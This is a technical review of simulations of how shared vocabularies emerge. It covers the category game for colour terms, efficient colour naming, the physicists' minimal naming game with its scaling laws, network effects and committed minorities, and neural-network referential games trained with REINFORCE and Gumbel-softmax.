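The *category game* separates the distinctions an agent can make from the groups it has names for, which the earlier model combined. Puglisi, Baronchelli and Loreto, in *Cultural route to the emergence of linguistic categories* (2008), reduce colour to a line from 0 to 1. Each agent starts with the whole line as one category. If the topic and another object fall in the same segment, the speaker divides the segment halfway between them. Both parts keep the old words, and each gets a new one. Words have no scores. After a failure, the hearer adds the speaker's word to its list for the topic's segment. After a success, both agents delete every word except the one used from their lists for the topic's segment.

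Objects in a scene are at least a minimum distance apart, which represents the limit of the agents' eyesight. If that distance is 0.01, an agent ends up with 100 to 200 segments. In runs with 100 agents, success usually passed 90% after roughly 500 games per agent, although the segment boundaries overlapped by only 60–70%.

The agents understood each other because neighbouring segments had come to share names. Suppose a colour falls in the speaker's "blue" segment but just outside the hearer's. The hearer adds "blue" to its list for the neighbouring segment, and if this happens again, "blue" may become that segment's only name. The boundaries between differently named groups overlapped by more than 90%. Talking therefore aligned the named groups far more closely than the individual segments within them. This may also explain how people with different colour vision can use the same words.

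The number of names stayed small even when the agents could make ever finer distinctions. Puglisi and colleagues compare this to the roughly ten basic colour words of many languages. *Cultural Evolution of Categorization* (2018), a review, calls the result a likely artefact, because agents in the model can lose words but never perceptual categories. In principle, the groupings could also keep merging until one word covered everything, but merging becomes so slow that their number hardly changes.

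In 2010 Baronchelli, Tao Gong, Puglisi and Loreto built human colour discrimination into this game. People notice smaller differences of hue in some parts of the spectrum than in others, so they varied the minimum distance along the line. They ran many isolated populations with this human pattern and many with a uniform limit. Colour names were more similar across the populations with the human pattern, and the difference between the two groups was close to that between the World Color Survey and randomly shifted versions of its data. Each population still had its own system. *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals* (2013), a later study of the same model, found that a population's history works against the uniformity that shared perception encourages.

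This shows separate populations coming to resemble each other without contact, which the 2005 simulations did not. A weak perceptual bias was enough to produce the resemblance, and no agent had innate categories.

### Accuracy against simplicity

In their reply to Wachtler, Steels and Belpaeme wrote that they knew of no evidence that efficient coding explains the colour terms of natural languages. Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues provided some in 2018, using a method called the *information bottleneck*. It scores a naming system on two quantities, both in bits. *Complexity* is how much a speaker's choice of word depends on the exact colour, and *accuracy* is how much the word tells a hearer about the colour. The best systems minimise

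complexity − β × accuracy

where β sets how much accuracy is worth. Each value of β has its own best score, and together these mark the limit of what any system can achieve.

In one example, four equally common colours are arranged in a circle: red, yellow, green and blue. Perception is blurred, so a speaker who sees one of them gives it a probability of a half and each of its two neighbours a quarter.

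| Naming system | Complexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 |
| One word for red and yellow, one for green and blue | 1 | 0.19 |
| One word for red and green, one for yellow and blue | 1 | 0 |
| Four words | 2 | 0.50 |

Two colour-naming systems with two words each can be equally complex, but the hearer may learn nothing about the colour from one that groups opposite colours. An efficient system groups similar colours, and it can have few words or many. Zaslavsky and colleagues found that the languages of the World Color Survey lie close to the theoretical limit of efficiency.

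In 2021, Rahma Chaabouni and colleagues tested whether neural networks would also develop efficient systems for naming colours. One network received a colour and sent a single symbol, which another network used to choose between two colours. The resulting systems came about as close to the limit of efficiency as human languages do, although the training did not reward simplicity. When the researchers let the networks send continuous signals instead of separate symbols, the systems became more complex and less efficient, which suggests that having to use separate words favours simple systems.

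*Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) shows, however, that many highly efficient systems divide colours in ways unlike any human language, and that Chaabouni and colleagues' networks also named colours differently from humans. The paper then adds *iterated learning*, in which each new generation of networks learns from the names the previous one used. Iterated learning and communication together led to systems that were both efficient and more human-like, which neither did as clearly alone.

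In *NeLLCom-Lex* (2025), networks first learned human colour names and then used them in games. Like people, they learned to use more informative words when the other colours were similar to the target. But some words drifted from their human meanings, so an agent might call a colour "gray" where a person would not.

### Resemblance to human colour terms as evidence

When Steels and Belpaeme extracted 11 colour categories from their photographs of nature, the correlation with human categories was 0.615, compared with 0.562 for categories extracted from randomly chosen colours. Most of the similarity therefore did not come from the natural scenes. Some of it may come from the colour space, which is modelled on human vision. Jameson remarked that agents with the eyes of a honeybee would form quite different categories.

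The more informative studies change one factor and keep the rest the same, for example by running the category game with and without human colour discrimination, or by comparing iterated learning with communication alone. They identify what makes a simulated system more human-like, and they refute the claim that only inborn categories could produce similar colour terms around the world. They cannot establish that human languages developed in the same way, because inherited categories could produce the same similarities.

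Records of a language changing provide more direct evidence. Researchers recorded colour naming in Nafaanra, a language of Ghana, in 1978 and again four decades later. Over that time the language gained several colour terms and stayed close to the efficiency limit. Its efficiency is not enough to establish what caused the change. In their commentary on Steels and Belpaeme, Debi Roberson and Catherine O'Hanlon suggested that new dyes and printed goods give people more colours to tell apart, and cited Mayan weavers whose colour vocabulary changed when new thread arrived.

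## The minimal naming game studied by physicists

The category game takes its rules for words from the *minimal naming game*, which Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues, including Steels, introduced in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (2006). Most of them were physicists in Rome. They wanted the simplest agents that could agree on a name, so that they could study large populations with the methods of statistical physics, the field that derives the behaviour of a gas from that of its molecules.

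### The rules and a run with four agents

All agents start with an empty list, and they talk about a single object. Each game has four steps.

1. The program picks a speaker and a hearer at random.
2. The speaker says a word picked at random from its list. If the list is empty, it invents a word and keeps it.
3. If the hearer does not have the word, the game fails and the hearer adds the word to its list.
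4. If the hearer has the word, the game succeeds and both agents erase every other word.

Here is a possible run with four agents:

| Game | Speaker → hearer | Word | Result | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 → 2 | *bako* (new) | fails | *bako* | *bako* | – | – |
| 2 | 3 → 4 | *tiru* (new) | fails | *bako* | *bako* | *tiru* | *tiru* |
| 3 | 1 → 3 | *bako* | fails | *bako* | *bako* | *tiru, bako* | *tiru* |
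| 4 | 4 → 2 | *tiru* | fails | *bako* | *bako, tiru* | *tiru, bako* | *tiru* |
| 5 | 3 → 2 | *bako* | succeeds | *bako* | *bako* | *bako* | *tiru* |
| 6 | 2 → 4 | *bako* | fails | *bako* | *bako* | *bako* | *tiru, bako* |
| 7 | 4 → 1 | *tiru* | fails | *bako, tiru* | *bako* | *bako* | *tiru, bako* |
| 8 | 3 → 4 | *bako* | succeeds | *bako, tiru* | *bako* | *bako* | *bako* |
| 9 | 2 → 1 | *bako* | succeeds | *bako* | *bako* | *bako* | *bako* |

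After game 9 nothing can change, because every agent has the same single word. Which word won depended on chance. In game 5, agent 3 had both words and could equally well have said *tiru*. Agents 2 and 3 would then have kept *tiru*, and three of the four agents would have had only that word.

### Why agents agree without scores

The minimal game has no scores, so the speaker has no best word to choose and picks one at random from its list. Kaplan's runs suggest that this should fail. His agents never agreed when speakers chose names with probability proportional to their scores, and choosing at random seems to favor the common word even less.

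Erasing rival words makes up for choosing words at random. A word that many agents know is more likely to succeed, and each success removes its rivals from the speaker's and hearer's lists. A rare word usually fails, and each failure adds it to one more list but removes nothing. In effect, the agents apply lateral inhibition at full strength in a single step. Baronchelli, Loreto and Steels (2008), in *In-depth analysis of the Naming Game dynamics*, conclude that scores and the choice of the best word are "unnecessary" for agreement. That conclusion covers agreement on a name for one object, but not the problem of stopping one word from standing for two meanings, which held up many of Kaplan's runs.

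### A long wait and a sudden agreement

A large population passes through three phases. At first most speakers have no word and invent one. Each agent is equally likely to play its first game as speaker or hearer, so a population of *N* agents invents about *N*/2 different words. Then the words spread through failed games, the agents' word lists grow, and hardly any game succeeds. Finally one word becomes more common than the others, and the others disappear.

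A rough calculation shows how long the lists become. Suppose that each agent has *k* words and that all *N*/2 words are equally common. The hearer then knows the speaker's word with probability 2*k*/*N*. A failure adds one word to the population, while a success removes about 2*k*, nearly all the words on both lists. Since most games still fail at this point, gains and losses balance when

1 ≈ (2*k*/*N*) × 2*k*, which gives *k* ≈ √*N*/2

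The longest lists therefore grow with the square root of the population, and the total number of words in all the lists grows as *N*^1.5. Baronchelli and colleagues confirmed this in simulations, and found that the number of games needed to reach agreement also grows as *N*^1.5. This is because, when the lists are longest, a game succeeds with a probability of about 1/√*N*, and a given agent takes part in about two of every *N* games. About *N* × √*N* games therefore pass before the agent first succeeds and can shorten its list.

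A population ten times as large needs about 32 times as many games. Kaplan's agents, which used scores, needed about 29 times as many, so agents without scores seem to scale about as well, although his set-up was different.

The final phase is short compared with the rest of the run. Its length in games grows as *N*^1.25, so its share of the run shrinks as *N* grows, falling to a tenth when the population is 10,000 times larger. Once nearly every agent knows the leading word, each success with it can delete many other words, which makes the next success more likely. The average success rate follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat for most of the run and then almost vertical.

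Baronchelli and colleagues compare this curve with the way new words catch on among people, who often use several competing words for a while before nearly everyone adopts one. They take the sharper transition in large populations as an explanation of how human language can scale up. The length of the lists is a difficulty for that claim, because by the estimate above, each of a million agents would at some point have to remember around 500 names for one object. People do not remember that many names for an object, although they also do not talk to a million others at random, as the agents do.

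### Lattices and shortcuts

In *Topology Induced Coarsening in Language Games* (2006), Baronchelli, Dall'Asta and colleagues let agents talk only to their immediate neighbours on a line or grid. Neighbours meet repeatedly, so they quickly agree, and the population splits into clusters that each have their own word. An agent hears only the few words used around it, so its list stays short however large the population is.

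Agreement across the whole line then takes far longer. At the border between a cluster that uses A and one that uses B, neither word has an advantage, so the border moves back and forth at random. The border is also narrow, with at most two agents having both words in 99% of cases. When two borders meet, the cluster between them disappears. Something that moves at random needs about *x*² steps to cover a distance *x*, and each border moves only about once in *N* games, because most games take place elsewhere. One cluster can therefore take over the whole line only after about *N* × *N*² = *N*³ games. On a grid the distance to cover is only √*N*, which gives *N*² games.

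Real social networks lie somewhere between a line and a crowd in which anyone can meet anyone. Most people's contacts know each other, but a few links between distant parts of the network mean that a short chain of acquaintances connects almost any two people. Such a network is called a *small world*. In *Agreement dynamics on small-world networks* (2006), Dall'Asta, Baronchelli and colleagues placed up to 100,000 agents on a ring, with eight neighbours each on average, and redirected a small share *p* of the links to randomly chosen agents.

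At first, clusters grow as they do on a line. When they reach the typical distance between shortcuts, about 1/*p* agents (100 if *p* is 1%), words begin to spread through the shortcuts to distant parts of the ring. The shortcuts initially slow the growth of clusters, because borders tend to stick near them. But the agents reach final agreement sooner, and the total number of games grows only as about *N*^1.4.

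| Who can talk to whom | Games to agreement | Games needed by ten times as many agents | Longest list per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone with anyone | *N*^1.5 | 32 times as many | grows as √*N* |
| Neighbours on a line | *N*³ | 1,000 times as many | does not grow |
| Neighbours on a grid | *N*² | 100 times as many | does not grow |
| Small-world network | about *N*^1.4 | 25 times as many | does not grow |

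A few long-distance links are thus enough to combine short lists with fast agreement. This explains how a large group could agree on a word better than the sharp transition in a fully mixed population does. Baronchelli (2017), in *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game*, reports about the same growth in the number of games for random networks and for networks in which a few agents, the hubs, have very many contacts. Hubs have longer lists than other agents because they hear more words. According to *Non-equilibrium dynamics of language games on complex networks*, however, groups that mostly talk among themselves can keep their own word for a long time, much as the three clusters in Steels's scored simulation did.

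### The two-word equations

Near the end of a run only two words may be left, and the model is then simple enough to solve on paper. Let *a* be the share of agents who have only word A, *b* the share who have only word B, and *m* the share who have both, so that *a* + *b* + *m* = 1. Anyone can meet anyone. Only four kinds of game change the number of agents with A alone:

| Speaker has | Hearer has | Share of games | Average change in the number with A alone |
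|---|---|---|---|
| A | both | *am* | +1 (the hearer erases B) |
| both | A | *am* | 0 (half the time +1, half the time −1) |
| both | both | *m*² | +1 (half the time both agents keep A) |
| B | A | *ab* | −1 (the hearer adds B) |

In the second row, the speaker says A half the time, succeeds and erases B. The other half of the time it says B, and the hearer adds that word. If one unit of time is *N* games, the four rows add up to

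d*a*/d*t* = *m*² + *am* − *ab*

and, by the same reasoning,

d*b*/d*t* = *m*² + *bm* − *ab*

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves

d(*a* − *b*)/d*t* = *m*(*a* − *b*)

The lead of one word over the other therefore grows whenever some agents have both words, at a rate proportional to its size. In the earlier examples, six of the ten agents start with A and four with B, so the lead is 0.2. It stays at 0.2 while *m* is 0, and begins to grow once some agents have heard the rival word and have both.

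If the two words are exactly tied, the population settles with about 38% of agents knowing only one word, 38% only the other, and 24% both. The tie is unstable because, in a finite population, chance soon gives one word a lead of about 1/√*N*, which then grows exponentially according to the equation. That word spreads to the whole population in a time proportional to log *N*, or about *N* log *N* games. Baronchelli and colleagues found the same scaling in simulations that started with half the agents knowing each word. Agents that start with empty lists need about *N*^1.5 games because they invent many words.

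The same calculation shows that only the hearer needs to erase its other words after a success. If only the hearer does so, the first row of the table still gives +1 and the second gives −½, so the lead still grows, at half the rate. If only the speaker does so, the first row gives 0 and the second averages 0, so the lead doesn't tend to grow and only chance can break the tie. This agrees with the simulations with many words that Baronchelli describes, where the number of games needed grew with *N* as in the usual game when only hearers erased words, but populations were much slower when only speakers did. The speaker therefore doesn't need to know whether the hearer understood, so one agent could address all its neighbours at once without waiting for replies.

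### Hesitant agents

In *Non-equilibrium phase transition in negotiation dynamics* (2007), Baronchelli, Dall'Asta and colleagues made agents hesitate. After a success, the two agents erase their other words only with probability β, and otherwise they change nothing. The first row of the table now gives β instead of 1. The second gives β/2 − 1/2, because the speaker no longer always erases B when it says A and succeeds, but the hearer still always adds B when it hears it. The two rows together give (3β − 1)/2, so the equation for the lead becomes

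d(*a* − *b*)/d*t* = ((3β − 1)/2) × *m*(*a* − *b*)

If β is above 1/3, a lead grows. If β is below 1/3, a lead shrinks, and the population moves towards a state in which both words are equally common. Each word then has a share of

*a* = *b* = (1 + 5β − √(1 + 10β + 9β²)) / (4β)

The article prints 17 where its own equations give 9. With β at 0.2, about 21% of agents have only A, 21% have only B and 58% have both. Individual agents keep changing their lists, but the shares stay roughly the same.

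The threshold of 1/3 comes from comparing how fast agents learn words with how fast they drop them. Agents always learn a new word when they hear it, so if they drop words too rarely, a minority word returns to agents' lists faster than successful games remove it. When agents start with empty lists, three words survive once β falls further below 1/3, and more survive as it keeps falling. The same kind of transition occurs on networks. If a network has large hubs, the threshold is lower when the program picks a random agent and then one of its neighbours, regardless of which of the two speaks. It stays at 1/3 when the program picks a random link and then assigns the roles of speaker and hearer by chance.

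### Two proofs of agreement

For the original rules, Baronchelli and colleagues give a short proof that the agents always agree in the end. From any state, one agent could speak twice in a row to each of the others, saying the same word every time. In the first game with each hearer, the hearer adds the word if it lacks it. In the second, both agents erase every other word. After 2(*N* − 1) games, or six for four agents, everyone has the same single word. This sequence is very unlikely, but its probability is above zero, so in an endless run it will eventually occur unless the agents agree some other way first.

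The proof gives no useful estimate of how long agreement takes. It also applies to hesitant agents with β at 0.2, since they too will eventually have a very lucky run in which they erase their other words every time. But a large population of such agents would stay divided for far longer than anyone could run the simulation. Showing that the population tends to move towards agreement is therefore more informative than proving that agreement is certain.

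De Vylder and Tuyls (2006), in *How to Reach Linguistic Consensus*, proved a result of this second kind for a different agent. De Vylder (2007), in *The Evolution of Conventions in Multi-Agent Systems*, restates it in detail. The agent remembers a limited number of the words it has heard, for instance the last 12, and works out how often each occurs. It then says the common words more often than it heard them and the rare ones less often. One way to do this is to square the frequencies and rescale them so that they add up to 1:

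| Word | Times heard in 12 games | Share heard | Share spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 5 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| B | 4 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| D | 2 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| A | 1 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

De Vylder calls such a rule *amplifying*. It keeps the words in the same order of frequency and increases the combined share of the most common one, the most common two, and so on. The main step of the proof shows that this property holds under random sampling. An agent with a short memory often gets a misleading sample, but on average its speech still amplifies what the population says. Suppose two words are left, 60% of the population's words are A, and an agent remembers three words it has heard. Averaged over all the samples it might hear, it says A 62% of the time. The gain is small, but it recurs as the population changes, until only one word is left.

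A memory of two words is too short for this rule, because the agent hears either the same word twice or each word once, and squaring changes neither result. Kaplan's agents, who used names as often as they heard them, also fail the condition, which explains why neither name won in his runs. Favouring the most common word is not enough either. De Vylder gives a rule that increases the share of the top word but makes all the others equal. With three words and short memories, a population that uses this rule drifts around a state in which all three are about equally common.

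The theorem assumes that any agent can meet any other, that the set of words is fixed, and that the hearer always learns which word the speaker prefers for the object. It describes the average movement of a population whose agents adapt quickly to what the others say, and De Vylder's simulations of 200 agents followed this average. Earlier proofs had assumed that each agent hears an unlimited number of words before the population changes, so a proof for agents with limited memory was an improvement.

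Baronchelli cites this theorem as proof that the minimal naming game always ends in agreement, but De Vylder writes that it does not cover an agent based on that game. The agent's list does not record how often it has heard each word, so the agent cannot be described as taking a sample and amplifying it. De Vylder expected that the theory could be extended to this agent but had no proof.

The same thesis shows that scores can keep a population from settling on one word. De Vylder analysed an agent that gives a new word a score of 0.5 and adjusts it in fixed steps. If the step up is only 0.01, a population that uses two words equally often can stay that way, because small departures from the tie die out. With full erasure, a tie is never stable, as the two-word equations show.

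### Committed minorities

In 2011, Jierui Xie and colleagues asked what happens if a few agents never change their word. In their version of the two-word game, a share *p* of the agents always say A and never add B to their lists, while everyone else starts with B. The committed agents otherwise follow the same rules as the others and talk no more often.

Their effect appears as one extra term in each equation, where *a*, *b* and *m* now count only the agents who can change:

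d*a*/d*t* = *m*² + *am* − *ab* + (3/2)*pm*

d*b*/d*t* = *m*² + *bm* − *ab* − *pb*

If the committed agents make up 5% of the population, these equations settle at a state in which 89% of all agents still have only B. About 5% have both words at any one time, but most of them soon return to B because nearly everyone they meet says it. As *p* rises, more agents have both words and fewer have only B, so a return to B becomes less likely. When *p* is about 9.8%, some 65% of agents still have only B. Just above that value, this state no longer exists and the whole population adopts A.

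In a finite population the committed agents always win eventually, because they are the only ones who cannot be converted. Below the threshold, the time they need grows exponentially with the size of the population, so in practice a large group keeps its old word. Above the threshold, the time grows only with the logarithm of the size.

The 10% figure depends on how easily agents in this model give up a word. One success with A is enough for an agent to forget B, even if it has used B successfully in hundreds of games.

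### People in the naming game

Damon Centola and Baronchelli tested the naming game with people in 2015. Participants played online in groups of 24, 48 or 96. In each round, the program paired them up and showed both partners a photograph of the same face. Each partner then typed a name for it. If the names matched, both earned a small amount of money. If not, both lost a smaller amount and saw what the other had typed. Players were not told how large the group was, and they earned nothing extra if the whole group agreed.

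The experimenters varied who could meet whom. In one condition, players were arranged in a ring and met only their four nearest neighbours. In another, each player had four partners whom the program chose at random from the whole group. In the third, players could meet anyone, and within a few dozen rounds almost all of them used the same name. In the other two conditions, players agreed with their own partners, but several names survived in different parts of the group.

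This is direct evidence that people can arrive at a common name through conversations in pairs, without a leader or knowledge of what the whole group is doing. Baronchelli writes that the minimal naming game correctly describes the results. The local names on the ring fit the model well. The fit is less clear for the random network, where agents in the model agree almost as fast as in a fully mixed population, but the human groups played for only a limited number of rounds. People also start with a stock of ordinary first names instead of inventing syllables, and some of these names are much more popular than others, so two strangers may match by luck.

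In 2018, Centola, Baronchelli and two colleagues tested whether a committed minority could change an established name. Ten groups of 20 to 30 people first settled on a name for a face. Then a few players working for the experimenters began to use a different name and never gave it up. Most of the other players switched when this minority made up about a quarter or more of the group, but the old name survived when it was smaller.

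The threshold for people was thus about two and a half times as high as in the minimal game, probably because people remember more than one success. Centola and colleagues modelled them as choosing the name that had been most common in their recent games. Such an agent switches only when the new name makes up most of what it remembers, which is less likely to happen by chance the longer its memory is. Neither 10% nor 25% is therefore a constant of human behaviour. Ten small groups are also not enough to measure the threshold precisely, and people with more than a few cents at stake may be less willing to switch.

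### What the simplification removed

The minimal game has become a standard reference for later work. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), for example, use it in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* to predict how groups of language models will behave. The game's main limitation is its assumption that no two agents ever invent the same word. *Bako* can then never mean both the ball and the cup, so words compete separately for each object, and studying one object is enough. In the scored naming game the competitions are linked, because a word that wins for one object may already be in use for another.

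Baronchelli and colleagues point out that homonymy becomes crucial once agents do not know exactly what a word refers to. In the minimal game the hearer always knows the referent, so it cannot pick the wrong object, and a game fails only if the hearer lacks the word. Andrew Smith's signal redundancy objection therefore applies fully to this game.

De Vylder and his co-authors made a similar criticism in a 2006 paper. They praised the new mathematical results but objected that these assumed "meaning transfer", whereas in real communication noise affects both what agents perceive and how they convey it. They proposed a form of cross-situational learning and showed in simulations that a population using it could still form a common lexicon.

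Unlike a person who says *pavement* but understands *sidewalk*, an agent also cannot keep understanding a word it does not use. An agent that knows both words forgets one after its next success. Synonyms can last only if agents hesitate, and the agents then use all their words equally often.

Baronchelli and colleagues argued that the rules were still simple enough to transfer to robots, but the evidence from robots is less encouraging for this whole family of models. In *Lexicon Formation in Autonomous Robots*, a thesis completed under Steels and others in 2014, Loetzsch tested the usual ways of forming a lexicon in simulations and on humanoid robots. These methods did not scale well when hearers had to guess the meaning of a new word, and they could not handle differences between what two robots see. Loetzsch instead gave each word a flexible meaning that agents could adjust slightly with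 every use.

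## Neural networks in referential games

Loetzsch's robots still kept a list of words. An agent made from a neural network has no such list and computes a word each time it needs one. The network turns an input into an output through a large set of numbers, its *weights*, and it learns by changing many of them slightly after each attempt.

### A population of networks in 1995

In *Auto-Organisation and Emergence of Shared Language Structure*, Hutchins and Hazlehurst describe a model they had published in 1995, the year of Steels's first simulation. It had four agents and 12 scenes, which represented phases of the moon. Each agent was a small neural network that received a scene as 36 numbers, compressed it into four numbers that served as its word for the scene, and tried to rebuild the scene from them.

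In each interaction, a speaker and a hearer saw the same scene, and each produced its own pattern. The hearer then adjusted its weights both to bring its pattern closer to the speaker's and to rebuild the scene more accurately. Matching patterns alone could have led all the agents to use the same pattern for every scene, like the agents who call both the ball and the cup *bako*, while rebuilding scenes alone would have left each agent with a private code. After thousands of interactions, the agents shared a distinct pattern for each scene, although their weights still differed.

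Similar scenes got similar words because each of the four numbers reflected features of the scene. A table cannot produce this similarity, but Hutchins and Hazlehurst count it as a weakness, since most human words do not resemble what they stand for.

Newcomers fared worse than in Steels's simulation. *Connectionism in Action* (2005), a summary of the original chapter, reports that an agent that joined a large group late had trouble learning its words, and one that joined a small group could wreck the agreement the others were reaching. Steels's newcomer a-26 started with an empty lexicon and quickly filled it, but a network produces some pattern for every scene from the start. A newcomer therefore has to unlearn its initial responses, and it passes them on whenever it speaks.

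Andrew Smith's signal redundancy objection applies to this model because the hearer always saw the scene and so did not need the word. In a 1998 successor model, Hutchins and Hazlehurst made the speaker direct the hearer's gaze to one object among several.

### Two networks and two photographs

Neural networks large enough to handle photographs became practical in the 2010s. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, used them in a *referential game*, the deep-learning counterpart of the guessing game. One network is always the speaker, called the *sender*, and the other is always the hearer, called the *receiver*.

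1. The program picks two of 463 concepts, such as *cat* and *car*, and a photograph of each. One photograph is the target.
2. The sender sees both photographs, with the target always first, and sends one symbol from a fixed set of 10 or 100.
3. The receiver sees the symbol and the two photographs in random order, and chooses one.
4. If it chooses the target, both agents get a reward of 1. Otherwise both get 0.

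The agents receive each image as a list of up to 4,096 numbers rather than as pixels. A separate network, already trained to classify photographs using labels supplied by people, produces these numbers. The agents begin with random weights, so their symbols mean nothing at first.

Lazaridou and colleagues tested two sender designs. The "informed" sender compares the two photographs feature by feature, while the "agnostic" one has no such structure. They also ran a harder game in which the two agents saw different photographs of the same concepts, such as a Chihuahua and a Boston terrier for *dog*. To see what the symbols meant, they grouped the concepts by the symbol the sender used most often for each and measured *purity*, the share of concepts that belong to the most common category in their group, such as mammals or weapons. In each cell of this table, the first figure is for the game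 with the same photographs and the second is for the game with different ones.

| Sender and available symbols | Symbols used | Success | Purity | Purity above chance, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed, 100 | 38 / 43 | 100% / 100% | 41% / 45% | 23 / 21 |
| Informed, 10 | 10 / 10 | 100% / 100% | 32% / 37% | 17 / 19 |
| Agnostic, 100 | 2 / 2 | 99% / 92% | 19% / 23% | 15 / 7 |
| Agnostic, 10 | 2 / 3 | 99% / 98% | 21% / 28% | 15 / 12 |

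Lazaridou and colleagues concluded that the symbols captured general properties of the objects, and that using different photographs encouraged this. The second conclusion is doubtful because, although purity rose in all four cases, its margin over chance fell in three.

The agnostic sender's two symbols are also hard to reconcile with the first conclusion. Lazaridou and colleagues thought that the symbols roughly separated living from non-living things. But if each symbol had stood for a fixed class, both photographs would have belonged to the same class in about half of all pairs, and the receiver could only have guessed between them. The success rate could then hardly have exceeded 75%, but it was 99%. The choice of symbol must have depended on how the two photographs differed. For example, the symbols could have meant "the brighter one" and "the darker one", which would distinguish almost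 any pair. The same dog would then get one symbol beside a lump of coal and the other beside a snowman.

In another experiment, the sender alternated between playing the game and learning the ordinary English names of 100 kinds of object. It then played with new photographs, most of which showed none of these objects, and people took the receiver's place. They picked the right photograph from each pair 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The sender produced *dolphin* for a photograph of the sea, and all ten people who saw that pair chose correctly.

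### How a network learns through a symbol

A network normally learns by *backpropagation*. The program measures the error in the output and works backwards, calculating for each weight whether a slight increase would make the error larger or smaller. The result is called a gradient. This method needs every step to respond smoothly to small changes, but the choice of a symbol does not. A small change in a weight usually leaves the symbol the same and occasionally switches it to a different one. The calculation therefore stops at the message, and the sender gets no gradient.

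Lazaridou and colleagues used REINFORCE, a method from *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns from rewards and not from correct answers. The sender gives each symbol a probability and draws one at random. If the reward is better than usual, the sender makes that symbol more probable for similar images, and if it is worse, less probable. The change in the weights is proportional to

(*R* − *b*) × ∂ log *p*(*s*) / ∂θ

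Here *R* is the reward, *b* is a baseline such as the average recent reward, *p*(*s*) is the probability of the symbol that the sender chose, and θ stands for the weights. Suppose that there are three symbols, the sender chooses the first, the baseline is 0.5, and a change of step size 1 acts directly on the scores from which the network computes its probabilities:

| Symbol | Probability before | After a success | After a failure |
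|---|---|---|---|
| First (sent) | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

The middle column looks like lateral inhibition, although nobody programmed it. The probabilities add up to 1, so a symbol's probability can rise only if the combined probability of its rivals falls. The rivals also gain when a symbol fails, which does not happen in the scored naming game.

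The reward does not reveal whether another symbol would have done better, so the sender has to find out by trying. This becomes slow when messages are long. Havrylov and Titov (2017), in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, let the sender combine up to 14 symbols from a set of 10,000, and used another method, the *Gumbel-softmax relaxation*. It replaces the single symbol with a mixture of all the symbols, in which the share of symbol *k* is

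*w*ₖ = exp((log *p*ₖ + *g*ₖ) / τ) / Σᵢ exp((log *p*ᵢ + *g*ᵢ) / τ)

The *g* terms are random noise, which replaces the random draw, and τ is a "temperature" that controls how evenly the symbols mix. With the three probabilities above and noise of 0.2, 1.0 and −0.3, the shares are 0.39, 0.52 and 0.09 when τ is 1. When τ is 0.1, they are 0.05, 0.95 and 0.00, so the mix is almost entirely the second symbol. The shares change smoothly with the weights, so backpropagation can continue through them into the sender.

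A mixture, however, can carry far more information than a symbol, and success dropped by up to 20% when agents trained on mixtures had to use real symbols. Havrylov and Titov therefore used a "straight-through" version. The sender transmits only the symbol with the largest share, but the gradient is calculated as if the sender had transmitted the mixture.

That gradient passes from the receiver's error through the receiver's weights to the sender. The sender learns how each symbol, including those it did not send, would have affected the receiver. Steels would call this telepathy, since one agent's learning depends on the other's internal workings. Under REINFORCE, only the symbol and the reward pass between them. A pair trained with Gumbel-softmax is better understood as one network with a narrow channel in the middle, and its success does not show that separate agents could reach the same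 agreement.

In Havrylov and Titov's game, the sender saw only the target photograph, and the receiver had to find it among 128. Agents trained with REINFORCE usually needed about five times as many updates as those trained with the straight-through Gumbel-softmax estimator, and developed less successful codes, except when messages were a single symbol long. The best-documented code succeeded in 95.65% of games, where guessing would succeed in under 1%. This code was partly hierarchical. Symbol 5747 in first position marked an animal, and further symbols narrowed this down to a kind of bear, but the same symbol in third position had no recognisable meaning.

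### Weights in place of a table

| | Scored naming game | Referential game of Lazaridou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What an agent stores | a score for each link between a word and a meaning | weights that it uses for every image |
| A new object | has no word until an agent invents one | gets a symbol at once |
| Words | agents invent and spread them | a fixed set from the start |
| Roles | each agent speaks and listens | one sender, one receiver |
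| Number of agents | typically 20 or more | two |
| Games | about 300 per agent to name ten objects | about 1.6 million for one pair |

The last figure comes from 50,000 updates of 32 games each. Havrylov and Titov's agents took about 3.5 million games to develop their code. Neural networks need more games than agents in the naming game partly because they have more to learn. An agent in the naming game already recognises every object and can store a word after hearing it once, whereas the networks have to learn which features of an image matter.

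Agents built from neural networks can deal with images they have never seen. Havrylov and Titov tested theirs on 40,000 new photographs. An agent that stores its vocabulary as a table of scores can learn a word for the ball without affecting its word for the cup, because each score concerns one link between a word and a meaning. Adjusting a network for one image changes its response to others, which lets it generalise but can also disturb a symbol that already worked.

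Because the set of symbols is fixed, agents do not have to invent words or eliminate dozens of rival ones. But 100 symbols are too few to name 463 concepts separately, so homonymy is unavoidable. Steels's agents gradually reduced homonymy, but here it does no harm as long as the two photographs in a game differ in whatever the symbol expresses.

With fixed roles and a single pair, the game also cannot test Steels' original question, whether a population can choose one of many possible codes. Coherence between speakers cannot be measured, because there is only one sender and the receiver never speaks. Success shows only that two networks can establish a code.

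The agents also do not form all their own categories. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) points out that models of this kind usually use fixed vision networks pretrained on other data. In the Talking Heads experiment, people chose which properties the agents could measure, whereas here the vision network had already learned from labels to tell cats from cars.

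### Codes that worked on noise

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, rebuilt the game of Lazaridou and colleagues and tested the trained agents on lists of random numbers in place of images. The agents still succeeded most of the time, where chance is 50%:

| Agents trained on | Tested on the same photographs | Tested on different photographs | Tested on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
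| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

When the experimenters switched the target from one noise pattern in a pair to the other, the sender changed its preferred symbol more than 99% of the time. It was comparing the two patterns rather than naming either one, as the two-symbol codes had already suggested.

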